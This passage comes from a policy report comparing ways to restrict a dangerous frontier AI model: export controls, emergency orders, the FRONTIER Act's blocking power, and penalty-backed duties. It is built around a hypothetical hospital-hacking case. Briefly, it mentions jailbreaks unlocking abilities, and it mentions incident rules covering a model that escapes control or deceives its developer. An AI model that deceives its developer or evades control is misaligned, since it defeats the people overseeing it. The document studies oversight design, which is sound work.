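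SIPRI suggests adding control-list entries for specific sensitive uses, such as facial recognition, and publishing guidance on when a model is "required" for a listed item. It warns that controls on every widely useful model would seriously disrupt trade and AI development. New Wassenaar entries need the agreement of all members, including Russia, so an entry for hacking models is unlikely to be added soon.

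China proposed its own controls on October 16, 2026. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft adds 14 technologies to the country's list of prohibited exports and 26 to its list of restricted ones. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The draft would bar companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, or of AI agents that serve national defense. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it isn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

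The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology. It excludes access through APIs, websites, apps and software sold as an online service (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A Chinese developer might therefore need a license to install its model on a bank's servers in Jakarta, but not to let the same bank use the model over the internet. BIS's advisory opinions on cloud software drew much the same distinction, but Lutnick abandoned it in June.

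The ministry says one purpose of the draft is to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. The draft is poorly suited to that purpose, because a foreign beginner could get the same help with an attack through an app. It is better suited to keeping Chinese technology from foreign competitors while letting companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still sell access abroad. AsiaOne cites a July Reuters report that Chinese officials had discussed going further and limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says companies warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and adoption abroad.

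China's draft does not cover technology that is already public, so Kimi K2.7, the open-weight model that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's tasks, would remain available. The draft would also simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. If Beijing began to refuse those licenses, users cut off from an American model would have fewer substitutes, and American controls would become more effective. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) adds that restrictions could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters, though other coverage of the draft does not confirm that figure. Such a limit would go out of date as smaller models improved, much like the American compute threshold. The public comment period closed on November 15, and exporters must register certain transfers until the ministry issues final rules.

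### An emergency order with limits

*The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, contains the most complete plan for fixing the American procedure. The plan has three parts.

Commerce would first publish its criteria for restricting a deployed model. The criteria would cover which abilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency instead of a bug to patch, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. Congress would then put the criteria into law and define what officials may demand of developers. The Atlantic Council wanted Commerce to publish them in the framework due on August 1, but the administration has kept that framework secret.

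Congress would also divide the work by statute. CAISI would test models, and BIS could restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would supply threat information. The Atlantic Council prefers CAISI to the NSA as lead tester because CAISI works under public agreements with developers, while the NSA's benchmark is classified.

This division would have mattered in June. By Anthropic's account, CAISI thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards, and if that was its view on June 12, BIS would have had no finding to act on. An agency whose job is testing models is also less likely to be swayed by a call from a rival or an investor.

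But CAISI would need more staff. The Atlantic Council describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release, but developers may release the model anyway if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute concludes that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If an emergency order depended on CAISI, a backlog would leave a dangerous model online.

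Companies may also stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to a shutdown. To address this, the Atlantic Council proposes that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer. CAISI would then need the right to test a model without its developer's consent.

The third part limits emergency orders. Before suspending public access to a deployed model, the executive branch would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm." The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive it within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

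In the hypothetical case, CAISI might need until Thursday to reproduce the laboratory's result. BIS could send its order that afternoon, Congress would have the finding by Saturday, and the order would lapse a month later. But officials could not find broad or ongoing harm, because nobody has attacked a hospital yet. They would have to wait for the first attacks, and hackers may spend months inside a network before anyone notices. A finding of serious and imminent risk would be a better test than a finding of broad or ongoing harm.

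The condition for renewal has a similar flaw. If the company hasn't repaired the model after 30 days, the model is as dangerous as before, but officials may have nothing new to report. Requiring them to show that the danger still exists would be enough.

The 30-day limit also would not have shortened the June order, which lasted 18 days, though it could help a company with less influence than Anthropic. An order still based on export law would not cover American attackers unless Congress gave BIS a power unrelated to exports.

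### A power to block a model for everyone

Shortly before the government used export law against his company, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should be tested and audited as airplanes are, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any model that fails. He would limit this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse.

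Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if their developers earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, prefers a standards body that the industry funds and the federal government oversees, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

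In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as one in which the model helps someone build a cyber weapon by providing assistance that isn't publicly available.

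The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which would run as follows:

- **Day 0:** The order takes effect when the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to respond and repair the problem first, but may skip this if the danger is too close.
- **Day 3:** Congress must have a copy and the reasons for the order.
- **Day 10:** This is the developer's last chance to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, after showing the developer all the information behind the order.
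- **Day 45:** The order lapses, if it hasn't already. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must have issued a final order with a full written finding. That lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

The order must also describe the conditions for lifting it, which Lutnick's June letter did not do. The order can cover everyone or only certain users, purposes or means of access. The Secretary could cut off public access to the hypothetical model on Monday evening and let hospitals' security teams keep using it.

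Even so, the developer would have little protection in the first weeks. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment, so the initial evidence could be as weak as critics say it was in June. Until the Secretary made the order final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds, so an 18-day shutdown could begin and end without a judge reviewing it. After a final order, the developer could argue that the decision was arbitrary, which is much easier to prove than the *ultra vires* claim that FedEx lost.

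The damage threshold can also miss large losses spread over many small incidents. If beginners used a model to rob 20,000 small businesses of $100,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near $1 billion. The hospital attack could qualify if it put more than 50 patients in serious danger.

The bill treats information available elsewhere more strictly than Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks does. It disregards such information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class that includes chatbots. A company therefore could not easily excuse a dangerous model by showing that competitors' models are equally dangerous.

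The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That appears to rule out another letter like the one in June. But Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a later Secretary could claim that this is a separate reason for a restriction. The developer would answer that the danger is the same, and a court would have to decide.

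*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does too little to set up the office that would carry it out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* is much more favorable and notes that the bill's requirements grow with the size of the developer.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would require Commerce to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it makes a dangerous model harder to stop and lets outside evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete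 to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

The court requirement is more defensible than its critics suggest. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the evidence is strong, and a judge would have asked Commerce in June for the facts it never published. But a judge with no technical training might hesitate for a week over a real emergency. Congress could avoid that delay by letting Commerce act first and requiring it to go to court within a few days.

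### Duties enforced by penalties

Lawmakers can also let the developer decide but make a bad decision expensive. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. New York has a similar law, and Illinois legislators added independent audits in SB 315, as IAPP's *A view from DC* explains. The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this with federal duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three state laws as targets of the Act's preemption clause.

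California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

The EU AI Act has larger penalties. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue every quarter for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion. Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can impose the same fines if the developer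 refuses. The duties and the recall power apply only to the European market.

In the hypothetical case, reporting duties might not produce a quick response. The state and federal definitions of a critical safety incident mostly cover harm that has already happened, stolen weights, or a model that escapes control or deceives its developer, so a newly discovered ability that nobody has misused may not count. The FRONTIER Act partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks as well as incidents. But clear definitions are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still hadn't settled which ones were "critical."

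Lawsuits have a different weakness, which is that a company may not have to pay for all the harm its model causes. Suppose the company expects a 10% chance that someone will use its model for an attack that does $1 billion of damage, an expected harm of $100 million. The victims would have to prove that the attack depended on the model and that the company was careless, so the company puts its chance of losing in court at 30%. Its expected liability is then $30 million. If a shutdown would cost $60 million, the company expects to save money by leaving the model on, even though the expected harm is larger than the cost of the shutdown.

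Liability works better before release, when a developer decides how much to spend on safeguards. It also lets a careful developer switch off a dangerous function immediately, without asking anyone, and the developer knows its own model better than the Commerce Department does.

### Objections to pre-approval

Some critics of the June order oppose any procedure for approving models, even a better one. The R Street Institute argues that every model, like all software, will have flaws that need patching, and that a government able to shut off a model over a flaw can use that power against any company it dislikes. Industry leaders had earlier persuaded Trump to drop a 90-day review by arguing that it would slow American developers relative to Chinese ones.

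Amodei's essay gives a more general version of the argument, that regulators often know too little to weigh complicated tradeoffs and that nobody can foresee a new technology's effects until it is hard to control. He thinks this was a good reason to wait in 2023 and 2024, when the risks were vague, but that Mythos made the danger to computer security clear. Skeptics can accept that the danger is real and still doubt that officials can measure it, since the government and Anthropic couldn't agree in June on what a single jailbreak had unlocked.

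Developers must also be able to meet any standard for approval. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that they cannot achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. A workable test would be based on how much harm a jailbreak allows, as in the FRONTIER Act.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, doubts that release is the right time to test a model. She told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that testers will be under pressure to finish quickly if they are holding up a launch, and that a model can leak or be misused inside the company before its release. She would assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Regular testing would also avoid delaying launches, the industry's main complaint.

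Anthropic would benefit from some of the rules it proposes, since a company with billions in revenue can pay for audits more easily than a new rival can. The proposed revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most startups, but a startup that grew past them would face the full cost of complying just as it began to compete with Anthropic.

These objections are strongest against a license that every model needs before release, and weaker against a power to stop a model after someone has shown that it is dangerous. In the hypothetical case, the public had the model for two months without asking permission, and the only open question is what happens on Monday.

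### The four designs compared

The table shows how each design would apply to the hospital case. The emergency order is based on the Atlantic Council's plan, and the power to block is based on the FRONTIER Act.

| | Published export control | Emergency export order with limits | Power to block for everyone | Duties and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate if an entry covers the ability, otherwise days to years | A few days, while CAISI tests the model | The same day | Immediate if the developer chooses to act |
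| Users covered | Foreign users outside exempt countries | Foreign users, unless Congress adds Americans | Everyone, or any group the order names | Everyone, if the developer acts |
| Evidence required | The model meets a published definition. | A written finding of broad, ongoing harm | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | None for the developer to act; proof of a violation or harm for a penalty |
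| Error correction | BIS can reclassify the model or amend the entry. | Appeal, and expiry after 30 days | A hearing, expiry after 45 days, then court review | The developer can reverse its decision at once. |
| Predictability | High, if developers can run the test themselves | Medium, because officials judge severity by published criteria | Medium, because officials judge what is imminent | High for the duties, low for whether the model stays online |

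For this model, a power to block is the best of the four options. The danger is the same whoever uses the model, no substitute exists, and the Secretary could act on Monday without knowing anyone's nationality. The drawback is that officials could also shut off a harmless model for up to 45 days on weak evidence. A hearing within a week would reduce that harm considerably, and officials with a strong case should be able to present it by then.

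The right restriction depends on the facts. If the only danger were that a foreign company might obtain the weights, a published export control would be enough and would not affect American users. If the flaw were minor and the developer were already repairing it, reporting duties would be enough. Congress can also combine these designs, as the FRONTIER Act already does by joining audits and reporting to the emergency power.

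It is uncertain whether Congress will pass any of this. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee as of the latest record in LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Amodei published five more principles for legislation on November 30, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democratic leaders favor a bill, and their party takes control of both chambers in January, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) and could veto a bill. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce both the FRONTIER Act and the Remote Access Security Act.
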